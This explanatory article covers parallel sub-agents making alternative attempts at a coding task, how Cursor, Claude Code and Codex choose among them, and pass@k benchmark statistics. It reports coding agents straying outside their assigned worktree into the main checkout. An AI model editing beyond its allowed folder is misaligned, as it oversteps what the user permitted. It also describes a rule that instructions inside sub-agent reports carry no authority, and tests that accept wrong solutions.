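# Parallel sub-agents that try alternative solutions to a coding problem, and who chooses among their results

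## What happens when several sub-agents work on the same coding problem?

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading files, editing code, running commands and checking the output until it declares the task done. Cursor (a code editor built around such agents), Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) and Codex (OpenAI's) all let a developer run several agents at once. Often one main agent, the orchestrator, starts the others, which are called sub-agents. Each sub-agent has a separate conversation from the orchestrator's and reports back when it finishes. The orchestrator decides what to do with the reports.

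Developers mostly use sub-agents to divide up work, but an orchestrator can also give them all the same problem and get back several complete solutions, of which the project needs only one. Each solution, called an attempt, is usually a patch, a set of code changes that a tool can apply in one go. This method, which developers call best-of-N, makes N attempts at a task and keeps the one that a chooser ranks highest. The chooser can be a model, a set of tests or a person, and which one is used matters a good deal.

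### Dividing a job, or attempting all of it several times

The two uses of sub-agents look much the same on screen, where a column of agents works at once. The Claude Code command `/batch`, which appears in Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel*, is a clear case of dividing the work. Claude splits one large change among 5 to 30 sub-agents, and each opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge its changes into the project. The developer wants all of these pull requests. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026), a guide to running many sub-agents from a script, names both patterns. In "fan-out-and-synthesize", the agents take separate steps of a job and a last step merges their results. In a "tournament", every agent attempts the same task by a different approach, and the attempts compete until one wins.

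The difference between dividing a job and trying alternative solutions matters most when something goes wrong. If one of twenty pieces fails, the job is incomplete, and pieces that work alone may still not fit together. With three alternative attempts, one can fail and two remain, and their code doesn't have to be combined. However, somebody has to choose among the attempts, and the project discards two thirds of the code.

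Some users expect parallel agents to divide the work and instead get several attempts at the same task. In the Cursor forum thread *What's the point of multiple agents?*, a user who had just tried the new feature asked how it was useful for every agent to do the same task. A Cursor employee explained that the point was to compare models and keep the best result. Several users replied that they would rather split a finished plan among the agents. The employee conceded that comparing attempts "has a narrow use case" and passed on another user's workaround for dividing the work with the same feature, in which a setup script numbers the agents and the prompt assigns a different part to each one. Coder, which makes a rival tool, distinguishes the two approaches by name, using "best-of" for repeating one request unchanged and "variants" for reusing a request with a different focus or scope for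 each agent.

### A slow page and three ways to fix it

Suppose the page that lists a web shop's orders takes four seconds to load. A developer asks for it to be faster, and three sub-agents each fix it in a different way.

One sub-agent adds a database index, a sorted lookup structure that lets the database find the rows it needs without reading the whole table. Another caches the results, so the server keeps the finished list in memory and reuses it for 60 seconds before querying the database again. The last adds a small summary table with one precomputed row per order, which the application updates whenever an order changes.

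All three attempts pass the project's test suite, a collection of small programs that run the code and check its output. But the cache has a fault. After someone marks an order as shipped, the page can still list it as unshipped for up to a minute. The tests don't catch this because each one starts with an empty cache, creates a few orders, loads the page once and checks the list. No test loads the page, changes an order and loads the page again.

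How bad the fault is depends on how the shop uses the page. Nobody who opens it for a monthly overview will notice the fault, but a packer who uses it to decide which parcel to send next might send one twice. The code may not show how the shop uses the page.

The shop is invented, but its possible fixes are similar to those in skills.sh's *Best-of-N Problem Solving*, a set of instructions that developers can add to Cursor. Under these instructions, the orchestrator defines two or three distinct strategies before it launches any attempts. In the example given for a slow database query, one attempt adds an index and rewrites the query, and another stores the answer in advance as a materialized view, a kind of summary table that the database maintains.

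### One run, from prompt to patch

A short prompt is enough to start the run:

> The orders page takes four seconds to load. Start three sub-agents, each in its own worktree, and have each one solve the whole problem: one with a database index, one by caching the results for 60 seconds, and one with a precomputed summary table. Each should run the existing tests, time the page before and after, and return a short summary, the patch and the test output. Compare the three in a table. Do not change my main checkout until I have picked one.

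Each phrase that assigns the index, the cache or the summary table is a directive, an instruction that tells one sub-agent which approach to take. Here the user wrote the directives, but could also have asked the orchestrator to think of three approaches. The prompt doesn't specify how up to date the list of orders has to be. The developer may not have thought about it yet.

The orchestrator now writes an assignment for each sub-agent, and a great deal depends on what it puts in. A model works only from the text in its context window, the limited stretch of text that it can take in at one time, and an ordinary sub-agent starts with a fresh one. Anthropic documents in detail what Claude Code loads into it:

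- a system prompt, meaning standing instructions for that kind of sub-agent;
- the message in which the orchestrator hands over the task;
- for most sub-agents, the project's own instruction files and a snapshot of the state of the repository.

A sub-agent starts without the conversation between the user and the orchestrator, and without the contents of the files the orchestrator has already read. Suppose the user mentioned earlier that warehouse staff work from this page all day. That remark is in the orchestrator's context, but the sub-agent that builds the cache has it only if the orchestrator copied it into the assignment. The sub-agent can't ask the user either, because Claude Code doesn't give ordinary sub-agents the tool for doing so. It therefore either makes an assumption about how fresh the cached data must be or never considers the question.

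Claude Code has one exception, the fork, a sub-agent that inherits the whole conversation so far. Anthropic recommends forks for trying several approaches in parallel from the same starting point, and they look like the better choice in this example because each fork already has the remark about the warehouse. Forks are also cheaper than fresh sub-agents when the task needs the same background, because the first request of each fork reuses text that the model has already processed. But a fork also inherits any mistakes in the conversation. If the orchestrator has already settled on a wrong explanation of why the page is slow, all three forks start from it.

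#### Keeping the files apart

All three sub-agents will probably edit the file that contains the orders query. In a shared folder they would overwrite one another's work, and each would test a mixture of its own changes and the others'. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* warns against letting two sub-agents edit one file in parallel. For alternative attempts, the usual remedy is to give each sub-agent a worktree, which is a separate working copy of a Git repository that has its own folder but shares the repository's history. (Git is the standard program for tracking versions of code.) Nobody has to reconcile the overlapping edits, as they would if the agents had divided the job, because only one patch is kept.

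Products differ in how strictly they confine an agent to its worktree. Claude Code has a setting that gives a sub-agent its own worktree. It then blocks shell commands that would redirect Git into the main checkout, and refuses a command if it can't establish from the text that Git will stay inside the worktree. Cursor used to enforce the boundary in code too, but now relies largely on emphatic prompt instructions never to work outside the folder. David Gomes of Cursor described the change in a conference talk, written up as AI Engineer's *Replacing Cursor’s worktree machinery with Markdown* (2026). He said that over a long session a model can lose track of the folder and start editing the main checkout, and that weaker models do so more. In his team's first tests, Haiku, a small Anthropic model, often strayed, while the Composer and Grok models did better. He gave no figures, and the tests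 did not include the very long sessions in which he sees the problem grow. Codex instead runs each task in its own cloud sandbox, an isolated environment preloaded with the repository, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025).

A worktree separates only files, which is a problem for the slow page because two of the three fixes change the database. If all three worktrees connect to the same development database, the index that one sub-agent creates will speed up the page for the other two, making their timings useless. The developer can prevent this with a setup script that gives each worktree its own database. Cursor runs such a script, if the user has configured one, when an agent starts in a new worktree. Gomes listed smaller drawbacks of worktrees: they take time to create, use disk space, and work only for projects kept in Git.

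#### What comes back

Each sub-agent works through its own loop of reading the code, changing it, running the tests and repairing what it broke, and stops when it considers the job done. Its trajectory is the full record of what it read, wrote and ran. The orchestrator has to wait for the slowest sub-agent before it can compare the results. When Gomes demonstrated the feature with five models on one task, four finished and the orchestrator waited for Opus, Anthropic's larger model, before comparing anything.

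Most of each sub-agent's trajectory never reaches the orchestrator. This is a main reason to use sub-agents, since three long records of file contents and failed commands would crowd the orchestrator's context window. In Claude Code, the orchestrator receives only each sub-agent's final report, and the record of the sub-agent's steps stays on disk for 30 days by default. The sample prompt therefore lists what to return, because otherwise the orchestrator might receive three reports with no code.

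The patch, the test output and the summary don't deserve equal trust. The patch is the work itself. The summary is the sub-agent's account of that work, so it will leave out any problem the sub-agent didn't notice, such as a cache that can show old data. Test output is more trustworthy than the summary but less so than the patch, because it comes from running the code, but the sub-agent copies it into the report and may omit something. An orchestrator with access to the worktrees can rerun the tests itself, and probably should. Claude Code marks a report as partial when the sub-agent ran out of its allotted turns, so that the orchestrator doesn't mistake an unfinished attempt for a complete one. It also heads each report with a notice that instructions or claims of approval inside it carry no authority from the user, so a sub-agent can recommend that the orchestrator apply its patch but can't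 authorise it.

#### Comparing, applying, discarding

With the reports in, the orchestrator draws up its comparison. For the slow page it might look like this (the timings are as invented as the shop):

| Attempt | Size of the change | Existing tests | Load time, from 4 s | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | One short script that alters the database | Pass | 0.5 s | Saving an order takes slightly longer |
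| Cache | About 30 lines in the code for the page | Pass | 0.05 s, but still 4 s whenever the copy has expired | The list can be up to 60 seconds old |
| Summary table | A new table, plus changes wherever the code alters an order | Pass | 0.2 s | If one of those places is missed, the list stays wrong |

The tests don't distinguish between the attempts, and the other columns favor different ones. An orchestrator will pick the cache, the only attempt with a known fault, if it goes by load time, and the index if it prefers the smallest change. Most people would decide by the last column, but no command prints that information. A person or a model has to work it out from the code, and a model that only reads the three patches might not.

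If the developer picks the index, the orchestrator applies that patch to the main checkout, or merges the branch that holds it, and removes the other two worktrees. In Cursor the user can do this with two commands, `/apply-worktree` and `/delete-worktree`. In Codex, `codex apply` applies the patch from the cloud to the local copy and stops with an error if there is a conflict. A conflict is quite possible, since the developer may have kept editing the main checkout in the meantime. For the same reason, it makes sense to rerun the tests after applying the patch.

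Discarding rejected attempts takes some care. Gomes mentioned users who started hundreds of worktrees and filled their disks, and his team kept only cleanup in ordinary code when they moved the rest into instructions. Deleting a folder also doesn't undo what an agent did outside it, so if the rejected summary table went into a shared database, it stays there until someone removes it separately.

### Who chooses in Cursor, Claude Code and Codex

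All three products can make several attempts at one task. They differ in what makes the attempts vary and in who picks the winner if the user doesn't specify.

**Cursor** has changed how it handles parallel agents twice in a year. According to the release notes, *New Coding Model and Agent Interface*, version 2.0 (October 2025) let a user run up to eight agents on a single prompt, each in its own copy of the code. The agents could use different models, which was the main source of variety. The user read the results and clicked "Apply All" on the one they preferred. Some users disliked this process. One wrote in the forum thread on multiple agents that comparing the code of each attempt was difficult, and that he would much rather open a running version of each and try it.

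In December 2025, Cursor 2.2 added a judge, a language model that reads the attempts and compares or scores them. Once every agent has finished, the judge recommends one attempt and adds a comment explaining why, according to Cursor's *Debug Mode, Plan Mode Improvements, Multi-Agent Judging, and Pinned Chats*. When a user asked on Cursor's forum what the judge looks for, staff answered that it analyses the logic of each solution and explores the codebase to confirm that the solution is correct. They said it does not specifically optimise for code size, style, architecture or cost. On the slow page, such a judge might catch the stale list if it counts that as incorrect. Nothing in the criteria staff described would favour the one-script index over the summary table, although a maintainer might care about that choice.

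In April 2026, Cursor 3 replaced the local version of this feature with a command. Cursor's documentation gives this example: `/best-of-n sonnet,gpt,composer fix the flaky logout test`. The orchestrator starts one sub-agent per named model, each sub-agent creates its own worktree, and the orchestrator waits for all of them to finish. It then comments on the results, perhaps with grades, and helps the user choose, preferably with a table. The procedure is written as about 40 lines of English instructions, while Gomes put the earlier version at perhaps 4,000 lines of code. Because the orchestrator is an ordinary agent in a conversation, the user can question its verdict or ask it to combine parts of two attempts, which the old interface did not allow. The command merges nothing until the user has picked a winner, so by default the user chooses, with a model's advice.

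Cursor's `/best-of-n` command had bugs at launch. In */best-of-n does not run parallel model worktrees*, danielcoder reported that the command started a single agent and ignored the models he had named. Cursor staff replied that it worked only in the classic interface, not yet in the new one. Another user then found that his agents ran in parallel but all showed the same default model. Staff confirmed the bug and later announced a fix. Until then, a user who thought he was comparing three models may have been comparing three attempts by the same model. Staff also confirmed that they had deliberately moved the old switch for running several models from the local editor to cloud agents. Cursor's documentation still lists `/best-of-n` for the editor.

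**Claude Code** has the features needed for a best-of-N run, but no single command that starts one. The user asks for several sub-agents or forks, in worktrees if they will edit code, and can give each its own directive, as in the sample prompt. Their reports go to Claude, which chooses among the attempts unless the prompt reserves that decision for the user, because nothing in the sub-agent feature makes Claude stop and ask which one to keep. The last sentence of the sample prompt is there to reserve the decision. If it is replaced with "apply the best one", the developer may never see the other two attempts.

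For larger runs, Claude can use a dynamic workflow, which Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* defines as a script that Claude writes for the task to run many sub-agents at once. The script keeps track of which agent does what, so the plan doesn't depend on the orchestrator's memory of a long conversation. One pattern such a script can follow is a tournament, in which a judging agent compares the attempts two at a time until one is left. With three attempts, it might compare the index with the cache, and then the winner with the summary table. A model chooses the result by design, but the user has a say before the agents start. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* says that the first time a workflow starts, Claude Code shows what it is about to run and asks for confirmation. It also warns that workflows use much more of a subscriber's allowance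 than an ordinary session.

**Codex** has the simplest version. A developer who sends a task to the cloud from the command line can set `--attempts` to a number from 1 to 4. OpenAI's *Command line options* gives the default as 1, and its newer Chinese edition keeps the same range. Every attempt starts from the same prompt, with no orchestrator handing out directives. Unless the user arranges otherwise, the attempts differ only because a language model's output varies from run to run, so all four might add an index to fix the slow page.

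The user chooses among the results. OpenAI's announcement, as quoted in *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*, invited people to explore possible solutions and "pick the best approach". Vaughan (2026), in *PatchFusion and the Pass@k-to-Pass@1 Problem*, describes how a developer does this from the command line, by calling up the patches from attempts 1, 2 and 3 in turn and reading them. He calls this the simplest way into best-of-N but adds that "selection remains manual". Some users have automated it themselves. In *Codex Pro suggestion to the product team*, a subscriber describes requesting four versions of every change, pasting all four patches and his original request into a separate conversation with GPT-5, and asking which version fits the request best. He wanted OpenAI to build in that step, which is similar to the judge that Cursor added in version 2.2.

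### What the coding benchmarks ask of an agent

Most of the evidence on whether several attempts help, and on who chooses well among them, comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic grading. Four matter here. SWE-bench Verified uses real problem reports from open-source projects on GitHub. The agent receives the report and the code and has to produce a patch, which hidden tests then grade, as The AI Engineer's *How OpenAI Codex Works* explains. LiveCodeBench collects self-contained problems from programming contests, each solved with a short program that must give the right output for hidden inputs. Because each problem carries its publication date, researchers can restrict a test to problems newer than a model's training data. In Terminal-Bench, the agent works at a command line inside a container on a job such as building a piece of software or repairing a broken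 configuration, and a script then checks the state of the machine. In ProgramBench, the most demanding of the four in scale, the agent gets a finished program it can run and the documentation, but not the source code, and has to write a codebase that behaves the same way.

In all four, "correct" means that an attempt passed the benchmark's tests, which can accept wrong solutions or reject correct ones. The cached orders page would count as solved on any benchmark whose tests never reload the page. The opposite error is also common. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified and said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and at least 59.4% of 138 problems that models often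 failed had tests that reject correct solutions.

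## Why can several attempts beat one?

Because these benchmarks record each attempt as a pass or a fail, the value of extra attempts is easy to calculate. Suppose an agent solves a particular task with probability p each time it tries, and no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case at least one attempt is correct, and researchers call the probability of that pass@k:

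> pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Take p = 0.4 and four attempts. All four fail with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.13, so pass@4 is 0.87. The early attempts matter most. Two already give 0.64 and three give 0.78, while doubling from four to eight only raises the figure from 0.87 to 0.98. (Where the result is a score, such as a load time, the corresponding quantity is the expected best score among the k attempts.)

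The project still needs one patch, so someone has to choose among the attempts. A chooser that picks at random succeeds 40% of the time, the same rate as a single agent. Suppose a better chooser finds a correct attempt in 70% of the cases where one exists. It succeeds 0.70 × 0.87 = 61% of the time. The selection gap is the difference between pass@k and the success rate of the chosen attempt. It is 26 percentage points for the better chooser and 47 for the random one.

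The random chooser already finds a correct attempt in 46% of those cases (0.40 divided by 0.87), because often two or three of the four attempts are correct, so 70% is a smaller improvement than it sounds. A chooser that scores below 46% makes four attempts worse than one. This can happen when wrong attempts share an attractive feature. For example, an orchestrator that always takes the fastest version of the orders page will take the one with the stale list.

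### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of runs

Nobody knows p in advance. Researchers run the agent n times on a task, count the c successes, and estimate from there. It is tempting to put c/n into the formula in place of p, but Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that this gives a biased estimate. They used another formula:

> pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

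C(n, k) is the number of possible groups of k from n runs. Since n − c of the runs failed, C(n − c, k) is the number of groups that contain only failures. Dividing the second number by the first gives the share of groups without a correct attempt, and the remaining groups have at least one.

If four of ten runs succeed, there are 210 possible groups of four runs. The six failed runs form 15 of those groups, so the estimated chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds is 1 − 15/210 = 0.93. The simpler formula gives 1 − (1 − 0.4)⁴ = 0.87. It is too low on average because it effectively lets the same failed run appear more than once in a group. Counting groups gives the right answer on average because each group contains four separate runs, as four real attempts would.

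If n equals k, there is only one group, and the estimate for a task is 1 if any attempt passed and 0 if none did. Several of the agent studies below do this because runs are expensive. This makes the estimate noisier, so Chen and colleagues generated 200 programs per problem even though they never went beyond k = 100. Either way, the published figure is an average over all the tasks in the benchmark.

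### When attempts fail together

One agent with an average success rate of 40% might have a 40% chance on every task, while another might have an 80% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest. Four attempts help the second agent much less. They almost always produce a correct solution on the half it can solve (probability 0.998) but never on the other half, so its pass@4 is 0.50.

| | p = 0.4 on every task | p = 0.8 on half the tasks, 0 on the rest |
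|---|---|---|
| One attempt, or a random choice among four | 40% | 40% |
| Pass@4 | 87% | 50% |
| Chooser that is right in 70% of the cases where a correct attempt exists | 61% | 35% |

In the last column, the chooser that looked useful is worse than picking at random. On tasks that agent can solve at all, about four in five of its attempts are correct, so a random pick is right about 80% of the time, while the chooser is right only 70% of the time.

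Real coding tasks have much in common with the last column. To build the training set for a coding agent, Song, Huang and colleagues (*SWE-Master*, 2026) had other models attempt thousands of software issues, 3 to 12 times each. The models solved most issues either consistently or not at all.

The clearest recent figures come from *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026), which planted security holes in real open-source projects and asked agents to find and repair them without saying what or where they were. Eleven agents each attempted all 250 tasks four times. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model running in Codex, succeeded in 64.2% of its attempts. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, its pass@4, the share of tasks solved at least once in four attempts, would have been 98%, with about four tasks unsolved. Its measured pass@4 was 72.8%, with 68 tasks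 unsolved. Astra succeeded in all four attempts on 138 tasks, compared with about 42 if every task had the same chance. Some of the repeated failures may be refusals, because an attempt counted as failed if the model's provider declined the request, and a safety filter that blocks a task once will probably block it again.

Who chooses matters only on tasks where some attempts succeed and others fail. Astra had such mixed results on only 44 tasks. All its attempts succeeded on 138 other tasks and failed on 68, so the worst possible chooser would score 55%, a random one 64% and a perfect one 73%. Claude Opus 5.5 had mixed results on 66 tasks, so the choice could change its score more.

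The lowest of those three scores is called pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) recommends reporting both pass@k, as the optimistic bound, and pass^k, as the pessimistic one. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), which tests coding agents on work other than fixing reported issues, scores were two to three times as high when at least one of three attempts had to pass as when all three did, so the result of running such an agent several times depends heavily on which attempt is chosen.

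Attempts can also all fail for a shared reason that has little to do with the model's ability, such as a fact missing from every assignment or a mistake that every fork inherits. More attempts of the same kind don't fix this, though attempts that use a different model or approach might. In CWE-bench, the three leading agents together solved 226 tasks at least once, while the best of them alone solved 198, but the three made twelve attempts per task between them and the best agent made four.

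### From a hundred programs to a million

Researchers were generating many solutions to one problem well before coding agents existed. The Codex of 2021 was an OpenAI language model, and the present agent took over its name. The model wrote short Python functions in one go, without running or repairing them. Chen and colleagues tested it on 164 handwritten problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one program per problem, and 70.2% when it had 100 programs per problem and only one had to work.

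A version of the model with further training on standalone functions solved 37.7% of the problems with one program and 77.5% when the tests picked the best of 100. Without the tests, keeping the program to which the model gave the highest average probability per word fragment solved 44.5%, which left a selection gap of 33 points. Ranking programs by total probability instead of the average could do slightly worse than picking at random.

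DeepMind's AlphaCode generated far more programs, up to a million for each programming-contest problem (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022, *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*). It could submit only ten of them, because contests penalise wrong submissions. To choose the ten, the system ran the example tests from the problem statement, which eliminated about 99% of the programs. It then grouped the rest by behaviour and submitted one from each of the largest groups. On the validation set, which the team also used to tune the system, each tenfold increase in the number of programs raised the share of problems solved by two to six percentage points, from 21.0% with a thousand programs to 26.2% with ten thousand, 31.8% with a hundred thousand and 34.2% with a million.

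In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) distinguished two things that such a system needs, coverage and precision. Coverage is the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, which for code is the same as pass@k. Precision is how often one can identify the correct attempts. They ran an open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, as an agent on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real GitHub issues that each need changes to only one file. The agent solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt. With 250 attempts, coverage rose to 56%, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time.

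On problems without tests, precision didn't keep up with coverage, because the automatic choosers could not pick out the correct solutions that extra attempts produced. On a set of mathematics problems, raising the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 increased the coverage of a small Llama model from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the best chooser improved only from 40.5% to 41.4%. One of the choosers took the most common answer, so it would miss a correct answer that turned up once in a thousand attempts.

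Coverage also grew more slowly than the formula for a single task might suggest. For one task, the probability that every attempt fails shrinks by the same factor with each new attempt. But in a benchmark, tasks with p = 0.5 are usually solved within the first few attempts, while those with p = 0.001 usually take hundreds or thousands. Brown and colleagues found that the curve often fits log c ≈ a·k^b, where c is coverage, k is the number of attempts, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and set of problems. In many cases, this means that each tenfold increase in attempts adds a similar number of percentage points to coverage. If p is zero, more attempts don't help. All eight Pythia models failed every contest problem in the study, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

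### What agents gain from four or eight attempts

An agent may spend an hour on one attempt, so recent studies use far fewer attempts. Besides CWE-bench and SWE-Master, two sets of results from 2026 include both single-attempt success and pass@k for named models.

In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave agents 69 long jobs. Each job is a chain of 5 to 15 requests on one codebase, such as updating a Lua interpreter through successive versions of the language, and counts as solved only if the agent completes every request. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) covers KleverBench, in which agents write machine-checked proofs about programs. The table gives the results in percent.

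| Model | Benchmark | Attempts (k) | One attempt | Pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | CWE-bench | 4 | 67.1 | 79.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | CWE-bench | 4 | 64.2 | 72.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | CWE-bench | 4 | 57.6 | 73.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Multi-step SWE | 4 | 18.5 | 31.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | KleverBench | 4 | 72.6 | 90.3 |
| SWE-Master (32 billion parameters) | SWE-bench Verified | 8 | 61.4 | 76.2 |

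The last two columns differ by 9 to 18 points, which is the most that a perfect chooser could add. That is enough to change the ranking of models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trails GPT-6 Astra by 6.6 points on single attempts but scores slightly higher on pass@4, because its results vary more from one attempt to the next.

None of these agents comes close to what the formula predicts from its average success rate. KleverBench shows that the shortfall can depend on the kind of task. It tests the same 31 programs under three versions of the programming language's rules. Under the ordinary rules, GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in 86% of attempts and solved all 31 programs within four. Under a version labelled "swapped", it succeeded in 59% of attempts. If every program had been equally likely to be solved, four attempts would have solved 97% of them, but they solved only 24 of 31, or 77%. In Multi-step SWE,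 nine models with four attempts each all failed on 38 of the 69 long jobs.

Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 trajectories from three models on SWE-bench Verified and found that the single-attempt score shifted by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they counted. An improvement of two or three points from a new way of choosing among attempts may therefore be noise.

*When Agents Fail* (2026) uses "Best-of-4" to mean success in at least one of four runs, which is pass@4, rather than the usual sense of a chooser picking one of four results. On 45 SWE-bench tasks, this figure was 19.4 points above the average single run in one configuration, but no chooser was involved in that gain.

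### Why a user doesn't get pass@k

Chen and colleagues described pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that knows the tests beforehand pick the best attempt. A developer who has such tests can achieve pass@k by running them on every attempt and keeping one that passes. This is possible for a bug that a test can reproduce and for a calculation with a known answer. Most developers have only the project's existing tests, and in the orders page example all three attempts passed those.

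Song and colleagues report in SWE-Master that a single attempt succeeded 61.4% of the time, the attempt their system chose from eight succeeded 70.8% of the time, and pass@8 was 76.2%. The system chose using a model that predicts test results without running the tests. It gained 9.4 of the 14.8 percentage points available, leaving a selection gap of 5.4. That is a good result, but the model's input included test cases for the task, which a developer with a new bug report may not have.

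Results are less encouraging across a wider range of tasks. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) tested agents on coding, web search, reasoning and tool use. Going from one attempt to four raised pass@k by roughly half on average. Every selection method they tried fell short of pass@k, and in some cases the chosen answers got worse as the number of attempts grew.

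Pass@k can also overstate the number of correct attempts, because more attempts give faulty tests more chances to accept a wrong one. Suppose a model can't solve a task at all, but the tests wrongly accept one attempt in a hundred. The benchmark would record the task as solved 4% of the time with four attempts and 63% of the time with a hundred. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that could give different results for the same patch. In the AlphaCode study, Li and colleagues estimated that 30% to 60% of the programs that passed the tests in earlier collections of contest problems were wrong. They reduced this share to 4% in their own collection by adding tests.

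A pass@4 of 73% on a benchmark is an average over many tasks. For a single task, such as the orders page, the chance that four attempts include a good one may instead be close to 100% or close to zero. The developer may not be able to tell which from the attempts, since four agents can agree because they are all correct or because they all made the same mistake.

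## How can the attempts be made different, and should the sub-agents share what they find?

Extra attempts help only where they differ, because four agents that make the same mistake are no better than one. A developer can get different attempts by running one prompt several times, giving each sub-agent its own instructions, using different models, or giving the sub-agents different starting information.

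Two patches for the orders page that both add a database index are the same solution, even if they name the index differently and put it in different files. A patch that builds a summary table is a different solution. *EliteReplay* (2026), a study of whether further training preserves a model's range of solutions, reduces each solution to a description of how it works, without the surface details. It then counts the distinct descriptions among the correct solutions in a group of k attempts. Pass@k doesn't measure this, because it is the same whether a group contains one working strategy or three.

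### Running the same prompt again

A language model writes one word fragment at a time. At each step it gives every possible next fragment a probability and draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws an unlikely one. A single draw can change which file an agent opens first, and therefore everything it does afterwards.

Rerunning an agent on the same task often produces nearly the same patch. In *AfterVibe* (2026), an agent did each of 72 tasks three times, starting from the same code and the same written specification. When two attempts at a task both passed, their patches had an average similarity of 0.89, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how many short runs of characters two texts share. Unrelated patches scored 0.18, and a patch compared with a copy that lacked one line scored 0.98. The specification probably explains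 part of the similarity between attempts, since a detailed one leaves the agent less to decide.

Plans can be just as similar. In the Cursor forum thread *Multi Agent Planning (LLM Council)*, a user who had four agents each draft a plan called the differences "very subtle" and asked for another agent to review them. This is one person's impression, and the user didn't say which models wrote the plans.

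Failed attempts resemble one another too. In *SWE-Trail*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had the model GLM-5.1 make five independent attempts at each of 300 software issues. One attempt per issue solved 58.4 issues on average. A second attempt added 13.1, a third 8.0, a fourth 5.1 and a fifth 3.4. When two attempts at an issue both failed, an average of 84% of the files that either had changed were changed by both. On 93 of the 198 issues where Li and colleagues could measure this, all the failed attempts changed exactly the same files. Two different fixes can be in the same file, so this overlap doesn't show that the agents tried the same fix. But it suggests that an agent that fails because it is working on the wrong file will often choose the wrong file again on another attempt.

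Random variation sometimes decides the outcome. On 43 issues with both successes and failures, Li and colleagues had two models separately compare the most similar successful and failed attempts. In 26 of the issues, GPT-5.6 Sol found a point where both attempts had reached a similar state and then took different but reasonable next steps. GLM-5.1 found such a point in 31, and the two models agreed on 20. These steps can be ordinary. For example, on one issue, every failed attempt edited the code and then kept reading without running the tests.

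Raising the temperature may not make the attempts more varied. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Wu and others in which a model's code varied less than the code in its training data. Changing the temperature or the prompt did not solve the problem.

### Assigning each sub-agent an approach

A directive tells a sub-agent which approach to take before it starts. Suppose a model with no directive adds an index to fix the slow orders page nine times out of ten. The probability that three such attempts all add an index is 0.9³, or about 0.73. If one sub-agent is told to add an index, another a cache and the third a summary table, all three won't add an index unless sub-agents ignore their directives.

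The drawback of directives is that fewer sub-agents try the most likely approach. Suppose only an index suits this shop, and an agent implements it correctly 80% of the time. If three agents try it, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.2³ = 0.99. If only one tries it, the probability is 0.80. But if the delay has another cause that an index can't fix, all three index attempts fail, while the directed group still has two agents trying other approaches. Directives therefore make most sense when the right approach is uncertain, and repeated attempts when the approach is clear but difficult to carry out.

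The instructions to the sub-agents also have to name different mechanisms, because "make it fast" and "keep it simple" could both lead to an index. The orchestrator is also a language model, so its list of three approaches may omit the same possibilities the sub-agents would have overlooked.

There is little direct evidence that directives improve the result. The work that Kim and colleagues cite gives reason to doubt that they do, although telling an agent to build a summary table is a much stronger intervention than rewording a prompt. The closest test with agents is a study of teams, described below, in which a manager had instructions to assign its workers different approaches.

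### Using different models

Models from different companies are trained differently, so they may prefer different solutions. In *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike*, Peng, Hu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max fix 339 real software issues. Of these issues, 262 (77%) had at least two different correct patches, counting the original developer's.

That comparison looked only at the code, so some of the differences may have been superficial. To see how the patches behaved, Peng and colleagues ran each issue's test repeatedly and counted the processor instructions. In 42% of the 262 cases, the correct patches differed by more than chance would explain. In one case, three repair strategies all passed the tests, but their instruction counts varied by more than a factor of two. The two with the higher counts brought back a heavy dependency that the developer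 had deliberately removed. Four runs of one model would presumably show some of this variety too.

Claude resolved the most issues (87%) but produced the fastest patch in only 15% of cases, while DeepSeek resolved the fewest (81%) and produced the fastest patch in 26%. A developer who wants fast code therefore has a reason to include both models.

Several models usually also make more attempts than one, so a fair test of mixing has to keep the number of attempts fixed. *Exploring Generalizable Automated Program Repair with Large Language Models* (2025) does this for five attempts at repairing a bug. Replacing some of the best model's attempts with a second model's raised the share of bugs repaired at least once by 2 to 5 percentage points:

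| Language | Best single model | Best pair of models |
|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 68.0% | 71.7% |
| Java | 62.6% | 65.7% |
| PHP | 58.4% | 63.1% |
| Python | 63.9% | 65.5% |

The last column gives the best pair found after testing, so a developer who picks a pair in advance will probably get a smaller gain. The second model can be weaker than the first. *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (2025) compared ten models and found that some problems were solvable only by a model with a lower overall score. The thirteen systems in *PATCHEVAL* (2025) together repaired 98 security vulnerabilities, while the best of them repaired 53, though the thirteen also had more attempts than any single system.

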